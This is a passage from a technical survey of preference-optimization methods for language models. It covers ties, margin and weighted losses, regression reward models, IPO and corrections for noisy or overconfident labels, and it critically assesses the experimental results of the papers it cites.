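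Liu, Ge and Zhu built a correction for the bias into DPO and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF. The corrected model beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons when judged by Llama 3 70B and 53.7% when judged by Qwen2 72B. They also used both judge models to look for ties among the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, about 2% of the pairs.

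When the training data mixed tied and untied pairs, the tie-aware method's win rate against DPO rose with the share of ties and was highest when every pair was a tie. With only ties, the tie loss doesn't change a policy that starts at the reference policy, so the highest win rate shows only that leaving the model unchanged beats training it with DPO on winner labels that carry little information.

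### Adding ties on purpose

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) uses ties to stop a policy from relying on features unrelated to quality. Suppose judges care only about accuracy, but accurate answers tend to be longer. DPO can lower its loss by rewarding length as well as accuracy, and the policy will then choose badly wherever long answers are no longer the accurate ones.

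Moya and colleagues identify two ways that training can give weight to length. Chosen responses may be longer on average, so that length predicts the winner directly, or length and accuracy may vary together across pairs, so that some of the weight that belongs to accuracy goes to length. They prove, for a simplified version of DPO, that either one is generally enough to give length some weight, and that more data from the same source doesn't remove that weight.

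If judges followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and cared only about accuracy, minimizing the full DPO loss with unlimited data would put zero weight on length. This is not guaranteed when the labels come from a threshold rule.

Tie training reduces the weight a model gives to irrelevant features. It adds pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in those features, and picks the winner of each pair at random. The loss function stays the same. Only the irrelevant features can create a reward gap in these pairs, so training can lower the loss on them only by reducing the weight of those features. Random labels reduce it on average because a label that contradicts the current gap changes the weights more than one that agrees with it.

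The main theorem states that adding these ties never increases the policy's overall reliance on irrelevant features, and strictly reduces it if the ties differ in features the policy is using. Relevant features keep their influence, because the two responses in a tie don't differ in them. If irrelevant features vary equally in every direction, their weight shrinks to at most

f·v / [f·v + (1 − f)·u]

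of its former size. Here f is the share of ordinary pairs, and v and u are the average squared differences in each irrelevant feature in the ordinary pairs and in the ties. With 25% ties and u = v, the weight falls to 75%. If the ties differ more strongly, with u = 5v, it falls to 38%.

The proof assumes that preferences depend only on the relevant features, that training only reweights a fixed list of features, and that reward gaps are small enough to treat the logistic curve as a straight line. It also requires a technical regularity condition. Language models violate at least the second assumption, so Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model.

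They trained the model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and a few other details didn't matter, but they correlated with quality in the training data. The added ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal quality but very different irrelevant details.

| Irrelevant details in the test | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
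|---|---|---|
| Correlated with quality, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Uncorrelated | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Training on ties didn't reduce accuracy on familiar data, and it raised accuracy by 22.5 percentage points when the correlation was reversed. The tie-trained model did better with a reversed correlation than with none. Relying less on the irrelevant details wouldn't produce that by itself, so the two test sets may differ in difficulty. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversal stayed near 25% however much ordinary data the researchers added, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

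*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that random labels weaken the bias in the ordinary pairs but don't cancel it. Its method instead labels the extra pairs in one direction, calibrated to offset the bias. This can cancel more of the bias, but unlike random labelling it depends on calibration, and its guarantee fails if the calibration is wrong.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examines which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent between its two responses, so the researchers first trained on ordinary pairs and then selected the ties with the largest reward gaps. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In another task, the safer of two responses always won, and during training it usually had more emojis too. When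 the emoji pattern was reversed, selecting the 500 ties this way raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

### True ties and coarse scales

In these experiments, the researchers could rely on the ties because they had constructed them. In the emoji task, for instance, they removed the emojis from a response and left its content unchanged. Equal ratings are weaker evidence of a tie. Two responses may get the same rating because they are equally good, like two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem, or because the scale is too coarse to separate them.

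When a coarse scale causes a tie, the best remedy is a finer score or a direct comparison in both orders, because the two responses do differ in quality. If the new judgement is also unclear, dropping the pair loses little. A label of one half is only a mild mistake. For example, if y would really win 60% of comparisons, the label sets the target reward gap to 0 instead of 0.41.

For a true tie, a finer score does harm because it creates a winner from noise or a preference for some style. It is better to label the pair one half, include it in both orders, or use a tie model. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report a comparison between tie models and the simpler label of one half, so the evidence so far doesn't show that tie models are better.

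Asking the same judge again won't distinguish the two if the judge has a lasting bias, such as a preference for markdown. A different judge, or the same judge shown the responses without formatting, provides a better check.

Averaging can produce another kind of tie, in which the responses have different strengths but the same average. Responses A and B in the four-response example both average 4.5, but A scores a point higher on instruction-following and B a point higher on honesty. A finer scale might not break the tie. Labelling the pair one half trains the policy to treat a point of instruction-following as worth a point of honesty, which is right only if the developer wants to weight them equally. Such pairs are also unsuitable for tie training, because the responses differ in features that matter.

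Selecting ties by their reward gap is risky when the ties come from ratings. A large gap may mean that the policy relies on something irrelevant, but it may also mean that the policy has learned a real difference that the judge's scale missed. In that case, training on the pair as a tie would weaken a preference worth keeping. The pairs with the largest gaps therefore most need a second judgement before a developer uses them as ties.

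## Should the size of the score gap be kept?

Soft labels distinguish a narrow win from a wide one, but they don't mark a definite winner. A developer can keep a definite winner and still use the size of the gap by setting a margin inside the loss based on the gap, multiplying the loss by a weight based on the gap, or dropping pairs whose gap is too small.

### Margins, weights and minimum gaps

With y as the chosen response and Δ as the reward gap, the ordinary loss is −log σ(Δ). Meta's developers introduced a margin loss for Llama 2, which subtracts a margin m before applying the logistic function:

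−log σ(Δ − m).

The margin is larger for stronger preferences. For UltraRM, Cui and colleagues used the score gap itself. A weighted loss leaves the inside alone and multiplies the result:

−w log σ(Δ).

HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) calls this the scaled Bradley-Terry loss when w is the strength of the preference. A pair with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of the pair. A minimum gap is the special case in which w is 0 for close pairs and 1 for all others.

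The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart at the start of training (Δ = 0) and after the model has learned a gap of 4.

| Loss | Score gap 0.25, Δ = 0 | Score gap 4, Δ = 0 | Score gap 0.25, Δ = 4 | Score gap 4, Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Weight equal to the score gap | 0.13 | 2.00 | below 0.01 | 0.07 |
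| Minimum gap of 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, the margin treats the two pairs almost alike, while the weight makes one count 16 times as much as the other. The margin matters later, when it keeps pushing on the pair with the large gap after the ordinary loss has almost stopped pushing. Under all of these losses, the push weakens as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so there is no finite target, and a margin of 4 doesn't train the model to produce a reward gap of 4.

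A margin also changes what a model learns from contradictory records. Suppose y beats z in 73% of comparisons and each record has a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is smallest at a reward gap of 1, and the margin loss is smallest at about 1.65. Giving every record the same weight, instead of adding a margin, leaves the best gap at 1. A reward model trained with margins may therefore rank responses well but overstate the probability that the better one wins.

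Margins also depend on the units of the rating scale. If a developer moves from a five-point scale to a 100-point one, the score gaps and the margins grow by a factor of about 25, and the model has to learn far larger reward gaps before the gradient shrinks. With weights, only the ratios between pairs matter, since multiplying every weight by 25 acts much like raising the learning rate. In DPO, the effect of a margin also depends on β. At β = 0.1, the difference between the two log-probability ratios has to reach 40 before Δ equals a margin of 4.

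Wang and colleagues argue that weighting pairs by score gap handles annotation errors better, because people make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. The argument holds for ordinary rater noise but not for errors like the faulty 10s in UltraFeedback, which gave bad responses a large lead. Weighting multiplies the harm from such a pair, a margin prolongs it, and a minimum gap does not filter it out.

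### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

Wang and colleagues compared these losses on the same prompts and responses, which had both ratings and direct comparisons. The strength of preference, from 1 to 3, came from the comparisons. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs, and trained another to predict the helpfulness ratings directly. RewardBench checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Its overall score is the average of four categories.

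| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then ordinary loss | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin loss | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
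| Regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss scores 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than the other two pairwise losses in both settings. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 92% has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of tasks alone. A lead of 1.2 points is suggestive, but regression's 0.3-point lead over the scaled loss is too small to be meaningful.

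The way the researchers picked their results adds uncertainty. For each method, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) per run, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. The best of up to a dozen noisy scores is usually too high. After learning that 42 prompts overlapped with RewardBench, they removed them and retrained the best model, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Some of that drop may be a real effect of the overlap, but its size, a third of the scaled loss's largest advantage, gives an idea of how much the results can move.

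The benchmark is also dated. Several other reward models scored between 92 and 94 in October 2024, which left little room to tell good methods apart. Newer work such as *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses its successor, RewardBench 2.

When Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO, the differences almost disappeared. The ordinary, margin and scaled versions won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, and 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard. These results are too close to support the researchers' reading of the scaled version's results as a sign that strength of preference matters.

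The researchers gave no figures for their early attempts to convert ratings into pairs, but an appendix has figures for later ones. DPO on pairs converted from the helpfulness ratings won 32.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.4% for DPO on the direct comparisons and 38.1% for the model before training. For reward models, training the regression model further on converted pairs with the scaled loss changed its score from 93.0 to 92.9. This second result is weaker evidence against conversion than it seems, because the regression model had already learned from the same ratings and the pairs contained no new information.

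### The dispute over small gaps

Rater noise reverses the labels of close pairs most often, which is a reason to drop them. The argument for keeping them is that they make up much of the data, and that a model which already avoids bad answers has the most to learn from comparing good ones.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give evidence for both sides. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained LLaMA-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The larger the gaps, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. They attribute the harm from close pairs to likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the chosen response's probability as well as the rejected one's. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between the two.

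The proposed remedy, MixDPO (unrelated to the paper of that name), keeps the close pairs but changes their loss. It sorts pairs from largest to smallest score gap and uses DPO for those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the rest, raising the probability of the chosen response and ignoring the rejected one. At this threshold, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs go to fine-tuning. The table shows win rates for LLaMA-3-8B. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

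| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% |
| SelectiveDPO (drops difficult pairs) | 8.85% | 30.43% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning below 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning below 1 | 6.48% | 25.47% | not reported |
| MixDPO, fine-tuning below 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% | not reported |

MixDPO leads DPO by five points on the first measure, which is about three standard errors. But it lost almost four points on Arena-Hard, and other researchers had released most of the competing models, with their own training settings. SelectiveDPO, a 2025 filtering method that measures difficulty by the model's loss on each pair, nearly doubled DPO's raw win rate but did not improve the length-controlled rate, so longer answers probably explain much of its gain.

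The 7,387 pairs may be exact ties that the dataset labelled as wins, rather than pairs with small gaps. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest difference between scores, but their formula sends a pair to fine-tuning only if its gap is *below* 0.5. If both statements are right, only tied pairs go to fine-tuning. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found equal scores in about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs they examined, which is enough to account for the 7,387.

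On that reading, the last two rows of the table are the ones that test small gaps, and they favour DPO. Raising the threshold to 1 moved about 11,000 more pairs to fine-tuning, and the length-controlled win rate fell below that of ordinary DPO. At a threshold of 1.5, which moves half the data, the win rate was back to its level before training. Fine-tuning on many UltraFeedback responses seems to be harmful in itself, since a model that Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on all the chosen responses, with no DPO, had a win rate of only 0.27%. So the experiment supports keeping ties out of the DPO loss, though it doesn't show that pairs with a small but real gap need different treatment.

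Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, go further and recommend small score differences over large ones. They scored the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt by their similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. They put the third of prompts whose scores varied most in one group and split the rest by average score into a high-quality and a low-quality group. They then trained LLaMA-3-8B on each group with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that needs no reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval.

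| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| Random third | 13.47% | 4.90% |
| Widely spread scores | 8.59% | 4.23% |
| Similar scores, low quality | 11.55% | 5.17% |
| Similar scores, high quality | 17.73% | 25.24% |
| All data | 18.19% | 17.54% |

The third of the data with high-quality, similarly scored responses beat the whole dataset under SimPO and nearly matched it under DPO. The effect wasn't general, since all the groups finished between 6.65% and 7.20% with Mistral-7B and DPO. It also has little to do with small gaps, because the low-quality group had similar scores too and did about as badly under SimPO as the widely spread group. The quality of its responses set the best group apart. The researchers didn't separately test prompts with both high quality and a wide spread, because they put every widely spread prompt in the same group.

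The quality of the chosen response may also explain why large contrasts helped DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Its best-over-worst recipe selected from 30 responses, so the chosen one was usually good. In an older dataset with four responses per prompt, a wide spread may only mean that some answers were bad.

Disagreement between annotators may be a better reason to drop a pair than a small score gap. Wang and colleagues had discarded 10% of their pairs because annotators disagreed widely about them. When they put these pairs back and retrained their best model, its RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, although this difference has the same uncertainties as the others.

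### Confidence weights and dynamic margins

A developer who distrusts close pairs can also reduce their influence gradually. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a very small language model on a share of the human comparisons, usually 30%, and have it label the rest. If p is the probability that the small model gives to its preferred response, the pair's weight is

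w = 2p − 1.

The weight is 0 when both responses are equally likely to win and 1 when one is certain to win. It is 0.12 when the small model's scores for the two responses differ by 0.25, and 0.96 when they differ by 4. GDPO, the soft-label method described earlier, applies the same weight inside the logistic function, so the two methods have the same gradient at Δ = 0 and differ only later in training.

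The researchers compared weighting with a filter that kept only the most confident pairs. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than its answer from before preference training. Harmless and Helpful are the two parts of HH-RLHF.

| Data and policy | Top 30% of pairs | Top 40% of pairs | All pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, OPT-1.3B | 72.3% | 70.5% | 72.9% |
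| Helpful, OPT-1.3B | 70.1% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| HH-RLHF, OPT-1.3B | 67.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| Harmless, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Helpful, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 60.2% | 70.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 70.4% | 75.2% |

Weighting scored higher in all six comparisons, though most of the leads are small and each figure comes from a single run. A second test gave uncertain pairs more weight. It used p itself as the weight, so a coin toss still counted half as much as a certain win, and the Qwen model's average fell from 72.7% to 69.4%. Uncertain pairs did more harm than good here, which is plausible because the small models agreed with the human annotators on only 63% to 69% of pairs, so many of their close calls must have been wrong. Ratings from a strong judge may contain fewer errors, in which case the original, steeper discount on close pairs would waste more correct labels.

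In Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, the margin comes from the policy's own reward gap and needs no ratings. SimPO already subtracts one fixed margin from every Δ. Sun and colleagues give each pair its own margin γ, which they choose by minimising

−log σ(Δ − γ) + τ · KL.

The first term alone would lower every margin without limit, most strongly where Δ is small. The second term penalises margins for becoming too unequal, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Together, the terms give larger margins to pairs that the policy already separates clearly than to pairs that it barely separates.

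Adding dynamic margins to SimPO raised the average of three win rates for all four models tested. The average rose from 44.1% to 47.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 26.9% to 29.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, the gains for these two models were between 1.1 and 2.2 points, with standard errors of about 1.4. The larger gains were on Arena-Hard, where Llama's win rate rose from 31.5% to 37.3%.

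Sun and colleagues describe the method as robust to wrong labels, but their evidence for this is less convincing. When they reversed 20% of the labels at random, Mistral's average fell by 4.3 points with dynamic margins and by 3.8 points with the fixed margin, though dynamic margins still scored higher. Letting the policy set its own margins is also risky, because a close pair may have either an unreliable label or a correct one that the policy hasn't learned yet, and the method reduces the push in both cases.

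### When plain labels rank better than graded ones

Discarding the size of a preference can even improve a ranking. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study comparisons in which a judge names a winner and a strength, such as "slightly" or "much" better. They compare ranking two items by adding up the signed strengths with ranking them by counting wins alone, and prove that counting wins makes fewer mistakes once there are enough comparisons.

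For example, suppose y is truly better and wins 60% of comparisons, and the judge reports a strength of 1 or 4, each half the time, regardless of which item wins. After 100 comparisons, counting wins puts the wrong item first about 2% of the time. Adding up the strengths does so about 4% of the time, because the strengths make the total more variable without adding information.

That last point is an assumption of the model. The probability of an outcome k, where the sign of k gives the winner and its size gives the strength, is proportional to

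exp( φ(sign(k) · δ) + ψ(k) ).

Here δ is the true difference in quality, φ is an increasing function, and ψ makes some strengths more common than others. Because δ appears only together with the sign of k, it affects who wins but not how strongly the judge prefers the winner. Once we know the winner, the stated strength therefore gives no further information about the true gap.

If strengths do reflect the true gap, the result can reverse. In the Gaussian model of rater noise, a large score gap is evidence of a large true gap. When the true gap is small, counting wins needs about π/2 (1.57) times as many ratings as averaging the score gaps to reach the same accuracy. HelpSteer2's annotators seem closer to this case, since their strong preferences nearly always went with rating gaps of 3 or 4 points.

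The theorem also assumes that there are no ties, that scores are added or wins counted rather than a model fitted, and that the same two items are compared many times, whereas preference datasets usually have one comparison per pair. Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they used 70% of the users who had rated both to decide which film was better, then predicted which film each remaining user had rated higher. Counting wins predicted these choices more accurately than adding up rating differences. However, the test favours counting, because the film preferred by most users in one group is the natural prediction for what most users in another group prefer. Adding might have done better if the test had scored predictions of the *size* of the difference.

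### Regression on ratings

A developer who has ratings can skip pairs altogether and, like Bansal and colleagues, train a reward model on the ratings themselves by minimising

(r(y) − s(y))².

Training a model to predict the ratings directly, with squared error, uses every rated response, including the tied ones that the threshold rule discards. It also sets a finite target for the score gap. Two responses rated 4 and 3 should end up one point apart, while the ordinary pairwise loss would keep pushing their scores further apart. Random rating errors also have less effect. The best prediction under squared error is the average rating of similar responses, so a rating that is a point too high and one that is a point too low cancel out, whereas either error could reverse a label under the threshold rule.

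A regression model's predictions keep the meaning of the original scale. Wang and colleagues' regression model gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to remove every response below 3 from a dataset. Their best pairwise model gave RewardBench responses rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and a reward of −15 was equally likely to belong to a chosen or a rejected response.

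But regression inherits every problem of the rating scale. It assumes equal steps between scale points, and it has to learn the judge's severity, which would cancel out in a pair. It can also reduce its loss by predicting which prompts tend to get poor answers. GPT-5's scores had this weakness in Landesberg's test. If the judge rates several aspects, someone still has to choose how to weight them. Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on RewardBench itself, but their model for all five HelpSteer2 aspects still scored 92.4 on that benchmark, below the 93.0 for helpfulness alone.

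The mismatch between the two scales also affects which order of training works better. Applying the scaled loss after regression gave 93.7, the best result in the comparison. The reverse order gave 92.2, worse than regression alone. Wang and colleagues explain that the pairwise model's rewards range from −35 to 5 when regression begins, while the ratings it must predict range from 0 to 4, so the initial loss is very large.

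### Distilling reward differences into the policy

A regression model still has to pass what it has learned to the policy. Direct reward distillation and policy optimization (DRDO), Nath and colleagues' method, does this by having the policy imitate *differences* in reward. It starts with an "oracle", a reward model trained on preference pairs with the loss

−(1 − α) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − α log P(y),

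where P(y) is the probability that the oracle, which is also a language model, gives to the chosen response. The second term preserves its ability to write, which the researchers expect to make its rewards more reliable on unfamiliar responses. The policy then learns to reproduce the oracle's reward difference for each pair, and at the same time learns from the plain chosen/rejected labels. It needs no reference policy.

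Training a policy to match the difference between two rewards combines some advantages of pairs and of regression. Anything that raises both rewards equally cancels out, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the size of the gap remains as a finite target. If the oracle scores two responses 0.2 apart, training does not push the policy to separate them by 5. Nath and colleagues report that policies trained this way earned higher average rewards than those trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and on a set of summaries, and held up better on average when preference labels were noisy. They also report an advantage over e-DPO, an earlier method that distils rewards into DPO's implicit reward and requires several reward models.

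When people split evenly between two responses, DPO correctly learns equal rewards for both, and a distilled reward difference should be close to zero as well. Their objection that DPO fails to tell such responses apart is therefore weak.

Distillation also depends on the scale of the oracle's rewards. If the oracle is trained on winner labels from a threshold rule, its loss keeps falling as its reward gaps widen. The size of the gaps then depends partly on when training stops and how strongly the developer regularises the oracle. Distillation trains the policy to match these gaps as if they measured strength of preference. A developer could instead use score gaps from the original ratings as targets, but would have to decide how much reward one rating point is worth.

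## What do wrong or overconfident labels do to the trained model?

A preference label can be wrong about the winner, or right but more certain than the evidence supports. Noise and bias in the ratings produce wrong labels, while the threshold rule produces overconfident ones by treating a 73% chance of winning as a certain win. These errors affect training differently, and fixing one can make the other worse.

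### Labels that are too certain

The DPO loss depends on how far the policy has moved toward each response. Write h for the difference between its two logarithms:

h = log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − log[π(z)/π₀(z)].

The reward gap Δ is then βh. If y beats z with probability p, the average loss is smallest when σ(βh) = p, which gives

h = (1/β) · log[p/(1 − p)].

| Win probability | h at β = 0.1 | h at β = 1 |
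|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

In the first three rows, raising β from 0.1 to 1 divides h by ten, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy. In the last row, β makes no difference. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if y always beats z, the best policy never produces z, however strongly the developer penalises distance from the reference policy.

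This can happen even when the true preference is far from certain. A few voters can agree by chance, and most datasets have only one record for each pair, so fitting each pair on its own requires an infinite h.

Azar and colleagues argue that the problem arises because DPO and reinforcement learning on Bradley-Terry rewards both maximise the log-odds of winning. On that scale, raising the win probability from 0.99 to 0.993 is worth about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. They illustrate this with three possible responses, a, b and c, and one comparison of each pair, in which a beat both b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on a for every value of β they tried.

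### IPO

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the win probability itself instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the policy has only a limited amount to gain by moving away from the reference policy. The loss for a pair is

( h − 1/(2β) )².

At β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. The loss pushes h up when it is below 5 and down when it is above. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and y always wins. IPO's best policy gives y a probability of 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. DPO's best policy gives y a probability of 1 at all three values of β.

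IPO also handles contradictory records sensibly. If y wins a share p of the comparisons with z, the loss is smallest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β), which is 0 for an even split.

IPO's finite target limits how far the policy moves even when a certain label is correct. At that target, βh is always one half, and σ(0.5) = 0.62, so IPO moves the policy as far for a certain win as DPO would for a soft label of 0.62 at the same β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) adds that the fixed target may be too small to correct the reference policy's ranking. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, which can easily happen when the rejected response is shorter. With β = 0.1, IPO's target reduces that gap by only 5, so the trained policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

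IPO doesn't keep each response near its original probability either. Like DPO, it controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities (*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, 2023).

In practice, IPO has often done worse than DPO. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that IPO scored 3.8 to 7.8 points below DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for all four models tested, which came from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Infinite targets are a flaw in the DPO loss, but they don't seem to be what limits DPO's benchmark results.

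### Why DPO rarely reaches the extreme

One reason is that the push on a pair weakens as its reward gap grows. It is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. If training changed a single pair's gap in proportion to this push, widening it from 5 to 10 would take more than 100 times as long as widening it from 0 to 5. A model trained for only one or two passes through the data never gets near the optimum.

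The pairs also share the model's parameters, so a change that makes one concise answer more likely affects thousands of others. If concise answers win 60% of their comparisons, the other 40% keep the model from becoming certain that conciseness wins, even though each label records only which answer won. This protection covers only features that many pairs share. A large model that sees the same records repeatedly can still memorise individual winners.

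A separate reward model provides a further safeguard. Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularise reward models, so these models underfit the plain labels and give finite rewards. β can then keep the policy near the reference policy as intended. DPO lacks this safeguard because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

DPO loss can be a poor guide for early stopping. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate for the policy's own responses. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly, the loss can keep falling just because the policy becomes more certain. They recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate.

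### Random flips

Now suppose that errors reverse each label with the same probability f, whatever the two responses are like. The data show y as the winner if y truly wins and the label is right, or if y truly loses and the label is wrong. The observed win probability is

p′ = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = (1 − 2f)p + f.

With p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The table shows the values for the same pair at other flip rates.

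| Flip rate | Observed win probability | Reward gap learned | Comparisons needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

As long as f is below one half, the better response still wins most of its comparisons, so the order stays the same. But the preference becomes weaker, and the model needs more data to detect it. The last column uses the factor 1/(1 − 2f)², which *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives for its correction to the DPO loss.

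Random label flips partly offset false certainty. If y truly always wins, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers its observed win probability to 0.8, and the best-fitting reward gap becomes 1.39 instead of infinity. But the flips also shrink preferences that were already the right strength.

Random flips in test labels also lower a reward model's measured accuracy. But the better of two models still scores higher on average, so a developer can use noisy test labels to choose between them.

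### Flips that follow a pattern

That reassurance does not hold when the errors favour some feature of the responses. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. The judge labels those pairs correctly but reverses 40% of the pairs in which the shorter response is better. As in the random case, 20% of all labels are wrong. But the longer response wins 70% of the comparisons, whereas random flips would have left it at 50%. The model therefore learns to reward length, however many labels the judge supplies. Test labels from that judge contain the same error, so a model that has learned it will score better on them.

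If a bias reverses more than half the labels for some kind of pair, the model learns the wrong order for those pairs. This can happen even when the overall flip rate is low.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random and systematic label errors in a simulation where the true preference was a known direction in feature space. They reversed 10% to 40% of the labels and fitted the ordinary DPO loss. With random flips, the learned direction was off by 0.38 radians (22 degrees) on average. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error rose to 0.59 radians (34 degrees). With correct labels, the error was about 0.15 radians (9 degrees) in both settings.

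Flips can also depend on the true gap, since ordinary rater noise mostly reverses close pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a win probability of 0.9 and no flips, while the other half have a win probability of 0.6 and a flip rate of 0.4. The overall flip rate is again 20%, but the reward gap for the close pairs falls from 0.41 to 0.08. A uniform flip rate of 0.2 would have left it at 0.24. The model learns to avoid bad answers but very little about choosing between good ones.

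Whether errors concentrated in close judgements are worse than uniform noise depends on what the developer wants from the model. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a method that trains on judgements of which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. The method's win rates fell as uniform noise increased, but it was robust when the errors mostly affected judgements between preferences of similar strength.

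A wrong label does more damage on a clear pair than on a nearly even one. If the model has already learned that y is better by a reward gap of 3, a record with z as the winner pushes against that gap with a strength of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. On a nearly even pair, the push is about 0.5. The faulty scores of 10 in UltraFeedback led to wrong labels on clear pairs.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

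Two corrections use an estimate of the flip rate. Let L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the ordinary loss for a record. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, replaces it with

(1 − f) · L(Δ) + f · L(−Δ).

This is the soft-label loss with the same label, 1 − f, for every chosen response. Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, uses a minus sign and a divisor:

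[ (1 − f) · L(Δ) − f · L(−Δ) ] / (1 − 2f).

Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Each label is correct with probability 1 − f and flipped with probability f, and a flip swaps L(Δ) and L(−Δ). Averaging the two cases gives L(Δ) a weight of [(1 − f)² − f²] / (1 − 2f) = 1 and L(−Δ) a weight of 0.

The next table applies both corrections to a pair with a true win probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2.

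| Labels and loss | Win probability learned | Reward gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Flipped labels, label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Flipped labels, robust DPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |

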